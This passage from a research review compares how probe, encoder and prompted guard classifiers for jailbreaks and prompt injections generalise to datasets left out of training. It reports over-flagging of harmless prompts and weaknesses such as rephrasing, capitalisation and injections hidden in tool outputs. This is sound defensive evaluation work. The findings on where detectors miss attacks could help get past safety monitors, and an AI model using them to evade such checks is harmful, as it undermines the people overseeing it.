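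| Model | Cross-validation | Dataset left out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded scores in the last row would give 16.9.) A partial run on Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.910 with the dataset left out of training, no better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

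These AUROCs are pooled, so they partly measure whether scores are comparable across datasets, and here the scores also come from 17 separately trained probes. Leaving out a wholly malicious dataset also lowers the malicious share of the training data. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) showed that such a shift in class balance can by itself lower a pooled AUROC, though Fomin's equal weighting of the two classes should remove most of this effect.

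The accuracies on single datasets avoid the pooling problem. Six datasets have an official test split, so a probe trained on the same source can be compared with one that was not.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks, injections) | 50% | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
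| Qualifire (jailbreaks, role-play) | 40% | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron (emails) | 0% | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| Deepset (injections) | 37% | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (injections) | 30% | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, and the Deepset split has only 116 prompts, so its small gap is not very informative.

All these accuracies use a threshold of 0.5, which accounts for part of the loss. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. On BIPIA, a dataset of injections hidden in emails, code and tables, F1 was 17 points lower at 0.5 than at the best threshold. But on Jayavibhav, which has the largest gap in the table, the best threshold would recover less than one point, so almost all of the loss there came from how the classifier ranked the prompts. Within the mixed datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.655 on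 BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard.

The type of attack did not predict the result either. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the probes caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, the detection rate depended on the underlying model. The Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of the injections and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none. A developer could not have predicted these differences from the cross-validation scores, which were all above 0.99.

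### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin then looked for the cause inside the probe. Each of the 4,096 raw numbers responds to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, so for this analysis Fomin trained probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder. This separate network re-expresses the activations as a much longer list of features (131,072 for Llama), of which about 47 are active at any one token. The texts that activate a feature most strongly suggest what it detects. One feature seems to respond to toxic role-play, and another to chemicals and explosives.

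The retention measure compares a feature's coefficient in the full probe with its coefficient in each probe trained without one dataset, and keeps the smallest ratio:

retention of feature j = the minimum, over datasets i, of (coefficient of j without dataset i) / (coefficient of j with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 0.8 in the full probe and stays near 0.8 in every run except the one without Mosscap, where it falls to 0.1. Its retention is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. Retention is near 1 if the coefficient doesn't depend on any single dataset, and negative if leaving one out changes the coefficient's sign. Fomin counts a feature as a dataset shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

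Among the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) were shortcuts by this definition on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. On Llama, the share falls to 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% at 0.7. Eight of the 14 Llama features separated malicious from benign prompts only weakly. The other six separated them well in the full collection and would have looked like good evidence of an attack. One of these six kept only 3% of its coefficient when Jayavibhav was left out of training.

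A feature can have low retention and still be related to harm. Mosscap accounts for six of the Llama shortcuts, more than any other dataset, and it also supplied nearly all the attempts at password extraction. If a feature detected these attempts, its coefficient would still fall sharply without Mosscap, because few other training prompts contain them. But every Mosscap prompt also carries the same system message about a secret password, so a probe could instead rely on a feature that recognises this message and ignores what the user wrote, and that feature would have the same retention.

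A more direct test was to delete the 14 shortcut features. This barely changed the average AUROC over the mixed datasets, which fell from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features evidently carried much the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time with the autoencoder features and 89.1% with the raw activations, while guessing among the 18 datasets would give 5.6%. So a probe could easily use the dataset as a clue. These results don't show how much it relies on that clue, since a reader could also tell an Enron email from a password game.

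### Seven remedies

Fomin tried seven standard machine-learning methods for making a classifier ignore the source of its data, and measured the change in overall performance on datasets left out of training. The tuning was reasonable but not exhaustive.

| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalise the classifier for using information that identifies the dataset | +0.4, unstable between runs |
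| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each prompt by one over the size of its dataset | −1.0 |
| Weight each prompt by one over the square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

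The second remedy had large effects that nearly cancelled out. Accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and fell by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing (−0.02 points). About 9.2% of the norm of the probe's weights lay in the 16 dataset-identifying directions, compared with 0.4% for random ones. Fomin infers that information identifying a dataset partly overlaps with information about harm, and that a method would have to separate the two to close the gap.

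However, some overlap would appear even if the probe recognised only harm. Eleven of the 17 datasets have a single label, so knowing that a prompt is malicious already rules out several possible sources. A classifier that distinguishes AdvBench from a set of everyday questions will use harmfulness to do it, so removing the directions it uses will also remove some information about harm. Reweighting cannot break the link between source and label either, because recognising a wholly malicious dataset gives the right answer for every prompt in it, whatever the prompts' weights. A developer could weaken the link by collecting both benign and malicious prompts from each source, but none of the seven remedies does this.

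### What the single-label datasets can explain

Fomin compared the two procedures on only the mixed-label datasets to check whether single-label datasets produce the whole gap. With BIPIA included, accuracy dropped by 41.1 points between the procedures, but BIPIA is 95% malicious and so nearly a single-label dataset. On the other five datasets, the drop was 12.5 points, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2.

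The gap therefore also appears on mixed datasets, where knowing the source does not give away the label. But Fomin does not describe retraining the probes without the single-label datasets, so the probes tested on mixed datasets had presumably still been trained on a collection in which the source usually determines the label. Training only on mixed datasets and leaving each one out in turn would show how much of the 12.5-point gap remains. Some of the gap may come from differences between the datasets in what counts as malicious, which Fomin did not measure.

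An AUROC of 0.912 is also well above chance. The advantage over guessing (the AUROC minus 0.5) fell from 0.496 to 0.412, so 83% of it carried over to unseen datasets. That figure probably overstates how well the probes generalise. They correctly classified 99.6% of prompts from Dolly and 98.0% from OpenOrca when these benign datasets were left out, but the training data still contained other collections of ordinary instructions. Fomin's audit found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them benign, had an exact copy in another dataset. Even so, the probes caught 91% of AdvBench and 71% of LLMail without training on either, while flagging about 7% of benign prompts. That would be hard to do with knowledge of the training datasets alone.

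Fomin also asked the same Llama-3.1-8B directly whether each prompt was safe or unsafe, which provides something close to a base score. The table shows the share of malicious prompts that each method caught when both flagged 4.4% of benign ones. The probe's figures come from datasets left out of its training.

| Kind of prompt | Llama asked directly | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 85.8 | 67.0 |
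| Jailbreaks | 60.0 | 62.7 |
| Injections in emails, code and tables | 7.1 | 64.9 |
| Injections in tool outputs | 21.5 | 94.5 |
| Password extraction | 31.8 | 63.4 |

The untouched model detected plain harmful requests better than a probe trained on tens of thousands of labelled prompts. The probe did much better on injections, perhaps because asking the model about safety does not make clear that a hidden instruction counts as unsafe. Better wording closed part of that gap. In a smaller test on injections and benign prompts, adding three examples to the question raised detection from 11% to 46%, with 3.5% of benign prompts flagged. Telling the model that it was a security analyst raised detection to 93%, but it then flagged 19% of benign prompts.

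These experiments show what a classifier learns when its labels come from a fixed set of sources. The language model's weights never changed, so there is no before-and-after comparison to show whether fine-tuning damages the base model's representation of harm. That representation can evidently be found with few labels. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that 100 examples per class were enough to find a direction in the activations that also worked on three unseen harm benchmarks across 12 models.

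### Two sources, seventeen and twenty-nine

Edman and colleagues' results did not settle whether training on many sources solves the problem. Probes allow a rough comparison, because researchers have trained some on narrower collections than Fomin's and others on broader ones.

The narrowest training set pairs one malicious dataset with one benign one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven language models this way, using the instruction dataset Alpaca as the benign half. Accuracy was above 98% on unseen items from the same two datasets. On unseen datasets, the probes caught between 0% and 31% of HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of AdvBench. One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in Dolly and none of those in HarmBench. This is worse than flagging prompts at random, so a badly placed threshold can't explain all of these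 failures. The probe's malicious training data was a set of forbidden questions, so it may have learned to separate questions from instructions.

Wang and colleagues directly tested the reliance on phrasing. They had GPT-4o make malicious prompts harmless while keeping the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o then reworded those harmless requests, the probes on AdvBench and HarmBench classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The in-domain tests had not revealed this weakness, and they were so easy that a classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored above 95% on most of them. The Qwen Team's matched prompts about bombs and cakes target the same weakness.

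Increasing the number of training sources from two to 16 helped considerably. On Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' two probes caught 42% and 15% of AdvBench, while Fomin's probe, trained without AdvBench, caught 91%. The detection rate on HarmBench rose less, from 29% and 8% to 43%. Part of the improvement comes from having a similar dataset in the training data. When Fomin left out both AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy on the two combined fell from 71% to 45%.

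*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested five probe designs on 29 datasets containing 168,440 prompts. In cross-validation, the simplest design had an AUROC of 0.998. When the test dataset was left out of training, the average AUROC within the seven mixed datasets was between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the design. Pooling lowered the average for all five designs, in one case from 0.918 to 0.810.

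The two studies share 17 datasets, and both trained a linear probe on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The probe's average accuracy on those datasets when left out of training was 80.6% in Fomin's collection and 78.0% in the larger one. This small drop may not be meaningful, because the training procedures differed slightly and eight of the 11 additional datasets were wholly benign, but there is no sign that the extra sources helped.

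The larger collection also produced the most striking failure, on APIGen-MT, a dataset of harmless conversations in which a chatbot uses software tools over several turns. When APIGen-MT was left out of training, all five designs wrongly flagged at least 97% of it. David and colleagues attribute this to a drift in the scale of the scores. The drift may have arisen because two of the three remaining tool-use datasets consisted almost entirely of attacks, so a probe could lower its loss by treating tool transcripts as suspicious. This shortcut was not inevitable, since two of the designs correctly classified more than 99% of the other benign tool dataset when it was left out. David and colleagues conclude that the probes learn a mixture of the user's intent and the surface features that accompanied it in the training datasets.

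### Classifiers whose weights do change

Fully fine-tuned classifiers show the same pattern, though most of these results come from small encoders similar to BERT. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) generated a dataset of injections and harmless prompts and fine-tuned every layer of the encoder DeBERTa-v3. Accuracy was 100% on a random split but fell to 75.5% on a test made up mostly of attack types missing from training, such as instructions written in code or split into pieces. Flagging every prompt in that test would have scored 66.0%. The classifier caught fewer than half of the injections in a public dataset from another source.

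Adding just 24 encoded and split attacks to the training data raised the score on the relevant test items from 66.7% to 96.5%. Akhi concludes that exposure to an attack type matters more than the amount of data or the size of the model. But every encoded or split prompt in this dataset is malicious, so the classifier may have learned only to treat strange-looking text as an attack. Including harmless encoded prompts in the test would have shown whether it had.

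The format of the training data can matter as much as its content. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen released injection detectors and found that their rankings on BIPIA and on AgentDojo, a benchmark built from tool outputs, were unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 would mean the same order). At a threshold that flagged 1% of benign items, the detector PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in BIPIA and 2% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It had also trained on most of InjecAgent's attack instructions, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed InjecAgent's instructions inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52% of those it had seen in training and 56% of those it had not.

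These studies lack a score from before fine-tuning. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, September 2026) includes one, but only for false positives and on a source that was in the training data. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues further fine-tuned PIGuard and another released encoder, Prompt Guard 2, on 31,998 documents. Half were ordinary texts from eight collections, including Wikipedia, and half were similar texts with a malicious instruction inserted in the middle. Wikipedia text therefore appeared under both labels. Before this training, neither encoder flagged any benign Wikipedia text. Afterwards, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 47% of it and PIGuard flagged 39%.

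Prompt Guard 2's false alarm rate on Wikipedia rose from 0% after one pass through the training data to 31% after two and 47% after three. The rate never exceeded 3% on any other collection. F1 on the whole test set rose slightly between the first pass and the third, from 93.4 to 94.1, so a developer who chose the version with the best overall score would have picked the one that did worst on Wikipedia.

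A probe on the frozen activations of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same documents, flagged only 0.3% of the benign Wikipedia text. Szczepaniak and colleagues take this as a sign that the shortcut comes from fine-tuning the whole encoder, not from the data. The cause is still uncertain. The encoders read only the first 256 tokens of a document, so when an instruction is in the middle of a long article, they might see only plain encyclopedia text labelled malicious. However, the probe was trained under the same limit and still caught every altered Wikipedia document, which this explanation does not account for.

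Llama is also much larger than the encoders, with 8 billion parameters compared with 279 million and 184 million. The probe may therefore have avoided the shortcut because its features were frozen or because they came from a much more capable model. Freezing the two encoders and training only their output layers, or fine-tuning Llama itself on the same documents, would separate the two explanations.

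## Small classifiers trained on one dataset against a larger prompted model

Szczepaniak and colleagues' comparison could not separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of its training. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) held size fixed and varied the training. They fine-tuned two small models on a single safety dataset, sometimes with LoRA and sometimes by updating every weight, and compared them with a model twenty times larger that was given only an instruction. The small models did better on unseen prompts from the training dataset but much worse on two of three other safety benchmarks.

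### One dataset, two small models and an instruction

The small models are an encoder and a decoder from the Ettin family, each with 400 million parameters. An encoder processes a whole text at once, while a decoder processes it from left to right, as chatbots do. Both were trained on the same two trillion tokens, so they differ only in how they process text and in their pretraining task. The larger model is Ministral 3 8B Instruct. Its instruction was to answer "unsafe" if the prompt was a request for harmful content and "safe" otherwise.

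The training data come from Aegis 2.0, which takes its prompts from four earlier collections, including a set of jailbreaks that people had shared online (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025). Twelve annotators labelled the data, with at least three labels per item and about 74% agreement. They judged whole dialogues, and their majority vote also serves as the label for the prompt, so a classifier given only the prompt sometimes lacks the text the annotators were reacting to.

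Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,964 test items repeated a prompt from the training data, 34 of them with the opposite label. They removed these and the redacted items, leaving 29,095 training prompts and 1,709 test prompts.

The study tested three kinds of output. In the first, a new output layer, or head, chooses between the two classes. In the second, the decoder writes "safe" or "unsafe", and in the third it also writes a sentence giving a reason. Each version ran with 15 random seeds, except those that wrote reasons, which ran with nine.

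The held-out data came from four sources: WildJailbreak, ToxicChat, *OR-Bench* (2024) and a collection of forum posts. WildJailbreak contains machine-written prompts, both harmful and harmless, many of them phrased as jailbreaks. *OR-Bench* tests for over-flagging with harmless prompts that look alarming, and includes a smaller set of harmful prompts as a check. Some of the forum posts are jailbreak templates.

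The first three columns below show balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe prompts caught and the share of safe prompts passed, so random guessing scores 50.

| Model | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged (%) | Harmful OR-Bench prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, untrained | 51.5 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Decoder, untrained | 48.0 | 47.0 | 43.4 | 28.8 | 25.2 |
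| Encoder with head, full fine-tuning | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1 | 92.7 |
| Encoder with head, LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 37.9 | 89.0 |
| Decoder with head, full fine-tuning | 80.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 72.4 |
| Decoder with head, LoRA | 78.0 | 54.5 | 75.4 | 61.7 | 78.4 |
| Decoder writing a verdict, full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 45.7 | 73.9 |
| Decoder writing a verdict, LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 81.8 |
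| Decoder writing verdict and reason, full fine-tuning | 82.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 34.2 | 93.0 |
| Decoder writing verdict and reason, LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1 | 88.4 |
| 8B, written verdict | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6 | 94.7 |
| 8B, scored from its logits | 78.9 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 2.6 | 94.7 |

On Aegis 2.0, the best encoder scored 7.81 points above the 8B's written verdict (95% interval 3.49 to 12.13). The other three classifiers with a head led by 1.2 to 5.8 points, differences too small for the study to establish reliably. Some of the advantage may come from training on Aegis 2.0's way of applying labels. Ghosh and colleagues counted a prompt as unsafe if it was of a type that solicits a harmful reply, including jailbreak attempts that would have counted as safe under their list of harms alone. The training labels reflect this rule, but the 8B's instruction doesn't include it.

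The order reversed on WildJailbreak, where the trained models scored 8 to 23 points below the 8B's written verdict. It also reversed on OR-Bench, where they flagged 27% to 66% of the harmless prompts, compared with 2% to 3% for the 8B. The 8B still caught 94.7% of the harmful ones. The weakest decoder with a head flagged 78% of the harmful prompts and 62% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Results on ToxicChat were mixed. The four classifiers with a head scored between 4.8 points below the 8B's written verdict and 2.2 above it, and the two decoders trained to give reasons both scored higher than the 8B.

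### How much one dataset taught

The small models scored close to chance on all three accuracy tests before training, so they learned something from the labels that carried over to other datasets. After training, the best encoder scored 34.6 points above chance on Aegis 2.0 (the in-domain test), 32.4 above on ToxicChat and 19.6 above on WildJailbreak. For the four classifiers with a head, the margin over chance on ToxicChat was about nine tenths of the in-domain margin, while on WildJailbreak it was between 16% and 57% of the in-domain margin.

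But these untrained scores are a weak baseline. The untrained encoder flagged between 1% and 2% of both harmful and harmless OR-Bench prompts, and a model that flags almost nothing will score about 50 even if it ranks prompts well. The comparison of rankings covers only the trained classifiers and the 8B, so it doesn't show how well the untrained encoder ranked them. The untrained Ettin models also hadn't learned to follow instructions. The experiment therefore shows how much a model with little usable ability can learn from one dataset, but not whether the same training would damage a model that already classified well.

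How well a model transferred depended on more than the labels. The trained versions differed by at most 7 points in domain, but by up to 15 points on WildJailbreak and 39 points in over-flagging. Between seeds of the same version, the standard deviation was at most 2 points for in-domain accuracy but 9 to 20 points for over-flagging. Two runs with similar accuracy on Aegis 2.0 could therefore flag harmless but alarming prompts at very different rates.

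Putting every prompt in capitals, which leaves its meaning unchanged, also lowered the trained models' scores on Aegis 2.0 by 8 to 23 points. Extra spaces and quotation marks had little effect on the main comparisons. Alderete and colleagues checked ten of the capitalised prompts by hand and found that the original label still applied to all ten.

A model trained on Aegis 2.0 may learn to rely mostly on alarming words. Ghosh and colleagues mention adding difficult safe examples later as a possible way to keep guard models from becoming overly defensive. The released training data also include 5,000 examples, all labelled unsafe, that repeat prompts already in the data. These raise the unsafe share to 59.1%, compared with 52.8% in the cleaned test set. Alderete and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may contribute to the over-flagging.

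### Why a new threshold would not help

The over-flagging could come from a badly placed threshold, so Alderete and colleagues also compared AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold. The table lists them for the four classifiers with a classification head and for the 8B model, scored from its logits.

| Test set | 8B | Encoder, full | Encoder, LoRA | Decoder, full | Decoder, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
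| Aegis 2.0 | 0.862 | 0.927 | 0.915 | 0.896 | 0.871 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.903 | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.597 | 0.560 |
| ToxicChat | 0.951 | 0.925 | 0.899 | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| OR-Bench, harmless and harmful | 0.994 | 0.918 | 0.869 | 0.664 | 0.653 |
| Forum posts | 0.807 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.820 |

On the three held-out safety benchmarks, the trained classifiers score between 0.026 and 0.343 below the 8B model. The best encoder scores 0.130 lower on WildJailbreak, where it ranks the safe prompt above the unsafe one in 23% of pairs, compared with 10% for the 8B model. Changing the classification threshold cannot correct these ranking errors.

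Alderete and colleagues compared how often the models flagged harmless prompts after setting each classifier's threshold so that it caught as many unsafe prompts as the 8B's written verdict. The best encoder flagged 20% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak and 30% in OR-Bench, while the 8B flagged 5% and 3%. On ToxicChat, the encoder seemed to do better, flagging 4.4% against the 8B's 6.9%, but these figures count the 8B as wrong whenever it named neither label. Among the conversations where the 8B named a label, the encoder flagged 6.4% and the 8B 3.9%.

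The trained classifiers ranked the forum posts as well as the 8B model did, or slightly better. The labels mark whether a post is a jailbreak template, and some templates contain no harmful request. The 8B model was prompted to detect harmful content, which is a somewhat different task, while the small classifiers were trained on labels that treat jailbreak attempts as unsafe. About a third of the posts also appear in the classifiers' training data. This result is therefore much weaker evidence of transfer than the others.

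### Training, size or familiarity

The 8B model differs from the small models in more than its training, so the comparison does not show that prompting beats fine-tuning. It is twenty times larger, belongs to another model family and may have seen the public test sets during pretraining. It may also have an advantage on OR-Bench, because *OR-Bench* describes using GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro as moderators for its prompts, and another large language model may classify the same prompts as harmless. The gap was smallest on ToxicChat, the only held-out safety benchmark built from real users' messages.

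Fine-tuning the same 8B model on the same prompts would most directly separate the effect of size from that of training. Work on another 8B model suggests that size, or something else that comes with a more capable model, matters a good deal. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained small encoders to classify prompts and mark the words that explain the decision. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) later fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the same labels and marked words. The scores below are F1 after training on Aegis 2.0 alone.

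| Model | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the small encoders | 87.5 | 79.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |

The small encoder again scores higher in domain and lower elsewhere, but this time both models were fine-tuned. Their training methods differ, so the comparison is rough. Ghosh and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Aegis 2.0, and their best-known version had an F1 of 0.868 in domain and 0.821 on WildGuardMix's test prompts. A guard trained on this one dataset can therefore transfer fairly well. Neither the table nor the paper gives the same Llama's scores before fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the training helped or hurt it on the other benchmarks.

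### LoRA against full fine-tuning

There is no sign in the Ettin results that LoRA preserves more of the model's earlier training or fits the training source less closely than full fine-tuning, even though it trains about a fiftieth as many parameters. At the learning rates that Alderete and colleagues had chosen in advance, the LoRA encoder scored 2.1 points lower than the fully fine-tuned one in domain and 5.8 points lower on WildJailbreak, and it flagged 11 points more of the harmless OR-Bench prompts.

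The in-domain gap came from the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Alderete and colleagues tried six rates for each method on separate validation data, and both methods did best at a quarter of the original rate. At these rates, LoRA scored 84.45 and full fine-tuning 84.07, well within the two-point difference they had decided to treat as equivalent. The original rate had lowered LoRA's score much more than full fine-tuning's. All the transfer scores above come from models trained at the original rates, so the learning rate may also explain LoRA's weaker transfer.

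Whether the model read text in both directions or only left to right made a larger difference. Under full fine-tuning, the encoder outscored the decoder with a classification head by 4 points in domain and by 13 on WildJailbreak. It also flagged half as many harmless OR-Bench prompts.

### Adding a reason after the verdict

A model can predict labels using shortcuts, but to write a reason it must also represent something about what the prompt asks for. Alderete and colleagues tested whether requiring a small model to write reasons changes what it learns.

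Ministral 8B was given each training prompt with its human label and wrote one sentence justifying the label. For a harmless question about traffic, the justification was that the user wanted information to plan a journey. The decoder then learned to write the verdict followed by the justification. These justifications averaged 34 tokens. Because the verdict comes first, the justification cannot influence it when the classifier is in use. Any improvement in the verdicts must come from how the extra words changed the weights during training.

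With LoRA, adding reasons raised accuracy from 78.7% to 82.7% in-domain and from 55.7% to 69.0% on WildJailbreak. Over-flagging on OR-Bench fell from 66.0% to 29.1%, while the share of harmful prompts caught rose from 81.8% to 88.4%. Adding reasons also improved full fine-tuning, but the fall in over-flagging, from 45.7% to 34.2%, could have come from differences between seeds.

To find out why reasons helped, Alderete and colleagues retrained the LoRA version with three substitutes.

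| What followed the verdict in training | Aegis 2.0 | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7 | 66.0 |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2 | 58.1 |
| A reason written for a random other prompt | 80.3 | 44.3 |
| A reason written for another prompt with the same label | 81.1 | 40.7 |
| The reason written for this prompt | 82.7 | 29.1 |

The fixed sentence was as long as an average reason but did not improve accuracy, so length alone does not explain the benefit. Relevance explains only part of the benefit, because reasons taken from random other prompts still produced 59% of the fall in over-flagging, even though they carried no information about the prompt being classified. A model trained on these reasons learned to write stock sentences, often using the same one after both "safe" and "unsafe".

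The random reasons may have helped by slowing the fitting of the labels. The model learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps, after which that sentence added almost nothing to the loss. The model could never predict the random reasons, however, so they kept affecting the weight updates until training ended. A lower learning rate might have the same effect more simply. When Alderete and colleagues halved the rate for the version that wrote only a verdict, its in-domain accuracy rose to 80.4, about the same as with random reasons. They did not retune the version with proper reasons, so the benefit of reasons could be smaller than 4 points.

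Over-flagging fell the rest of the way, from 44.3% to 29.1%, only when the reasons were made to match first the label and then the prompt. This suggests that labels alone are a poor way to teach a model this small. Many rules fit the labels about equally well, and some of those rules fail on other data. But the reasons came from the same 8B model used for comparison, so the small model may also have learned some of the 8B model's knowledge about harm from them. Reasons written by people would help to separate the two effects. Even with reasons, the small model flagged about eleven times as many harmless prompts as the 8B model.

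Putting the reasoning before the verdict, as several recent guards do, has worked less well. Islam and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on Aegis 2.0. In-domain F1 hardly changed, from 83.9 to 83.6, but F1 fell from 82.8 to 79.8 on WildGuardMix and from 71.5 to 58.7 on ToxicChat. They attribute the drop to the standard loss, which averages over every token and so gives a long chain of reasoning far more weight than a one-word verdict. When they averaged the loss separately for each part of the output, F1 recovered to 83.3 on WildGuardMix and 70.4 on ToxicChat.

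*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares training a model to reason before giving a verdict with training it to give only the verdict, using a larger mixture of 127,465 examples. A Llama model with about a billion parameters averaged 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it. An encoder with 395 million parameters, trained only on labels, reached 82.90. However, several of the test sets share a source with the training data, so labels may have been enough because the test was mostly in domain.

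### Encoders trained on the votes of seven judges

Another study of Ettin encoders, *Do Encoders Suffice?*, reports more favourable results. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained versions with 150 million and 400 million parameters and tested them on two benchmarks absent from training, JailbreakBench and AILuminate. They report AUROCs of 0.939 and 0.929.

| | Alderete and colleagues | Jeon and colleagues |
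|---|---|---|
| Training sources | 1 | 14 |
| Training items | 29,095 prompts | 563,216 prompts with replies |
| Distinct prompts | 23,076 | 9,968 |
| Question | Is the prompt unsafe? | Is the reply harmful? |
| Labels | Human majority vote | Majority vote of seven automated judges |
| AUROC of the 400M encoder on held-out benchmarks | 0.773, 0.918 and 0.925 | 0.929 |

The best encoder in the Alderete study comes within about 0.01 of this AUROC on ToxicChat and OR-Bench, but scores far lower on WildJailbreak. Jeon and colleagues' training sources included WildJailbreak, ToxicChat and parts of OR-Bench. Their encoders were therefore trained on disguised prompts and on harmless prompts that sound alarming, which Aegis 2.0 may have lacked. They were trained on fewer distinct prompts overall. Most of the additional data came from putting the same prompts to 16 chatbots, using four attack methods.

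The task may also be easier, because a reply often shows whether the chatbot refused, and refusals sound similar across datasets. However, a simple rule based on the usual opening phrases of a refusal caught 96% of the harmful replies but flagged 75% of all replies. The 400M encoder caught 85% while flagging 13%, so it had learned considerably more than those phrases.

The labels make the result harder to interpret. The seven judges were other safety classifiers and language models with different instructions, and they agreed only weakly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement). Two of them followed the official procedures of JailbreakBench and AILuminate, the benchmarks that supplied the test items. Jeon and colleagues state that the test labels describe the original prompts. Yet their published precision, recall and flagging rates imply that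 only about 5% of test items count as harmful, which is hard to reconcile with two benchmarks made up largely of harmful prompts. If the test labels instead came from judging the replies, they would have much the same origin as the training labels, and disagreement over definitions would reduce the encoders' performance less than it did on WildJailbreak.

The rarity of harmful items also explains how a high AUROC can go with a low F1 (0.547 for the smaller encoder and 0.449 for the larger). At its chosen threshold, the larger encoder wrongly flagged only about 10% of the harmless replies, but these false positives outnumbered the harmful replies it caught by more than two to one. Jeon and colleagues attribute the low F1 mainly to noisy labels, because it rose to at least 0.80 on the items where the judges largely agreed, but those items are probably also the easiest to classify.

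Prompted models did not always outperform the encoders in this study. The AILuminate judge, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an F1 of 0.767, and a judge based on GPT-4o-mini had 0.706, both well above the encoders. But a judge that used Claude Haiku 4.5 with a different instruction flagged a quarter of all replies and had an F1 of only 0.319.

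## Released guard models and benchmarks that share their training sources

Developers of released guard models usually report an average score over about ten public benchmarks as evidence that the model generalises. Many of those benchmarks come from the same datasets as the training examples, so the average mixes in-domain and held-out tests. Readers can't tell how much each contributed without checking the list of training sources.

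### Three guards and their test sets

Many later guards have been trained on data from WildGuard's training set. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) trained its model on 86,759 items, about 87% of them synthetic. Language models wrote harmful and harmless requests, and an automated process turned some of them into jailbreaks by combining tactics found in real conversations. The remaining items came from chatbot logs and older human-written datasets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF and part of the Aegis training set. The accompanying benchmark, WildGuardTest, has 1,725 items from the same synthetic process as the training data. Three annotators labelled each item afresh, so the benchmark's labels are more trustworthy than those in the training set.

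Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained Llama models to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The 127,544 training examples consist of WildGuard's whole training set plus 27,186 items from BeaverTails, 10,798 from Aegis and 2,801 from ToxicChat. GPT-4o was given the correct label for each example and wrote the reasoning. All four sources also supply test sets for the final comparison.

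*RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. The model wrote several reasoned answers to each item, and training made the correct ones more likely. The roughly 10,000 examples came from the training splits of six datasets, and the main results cover the same six.

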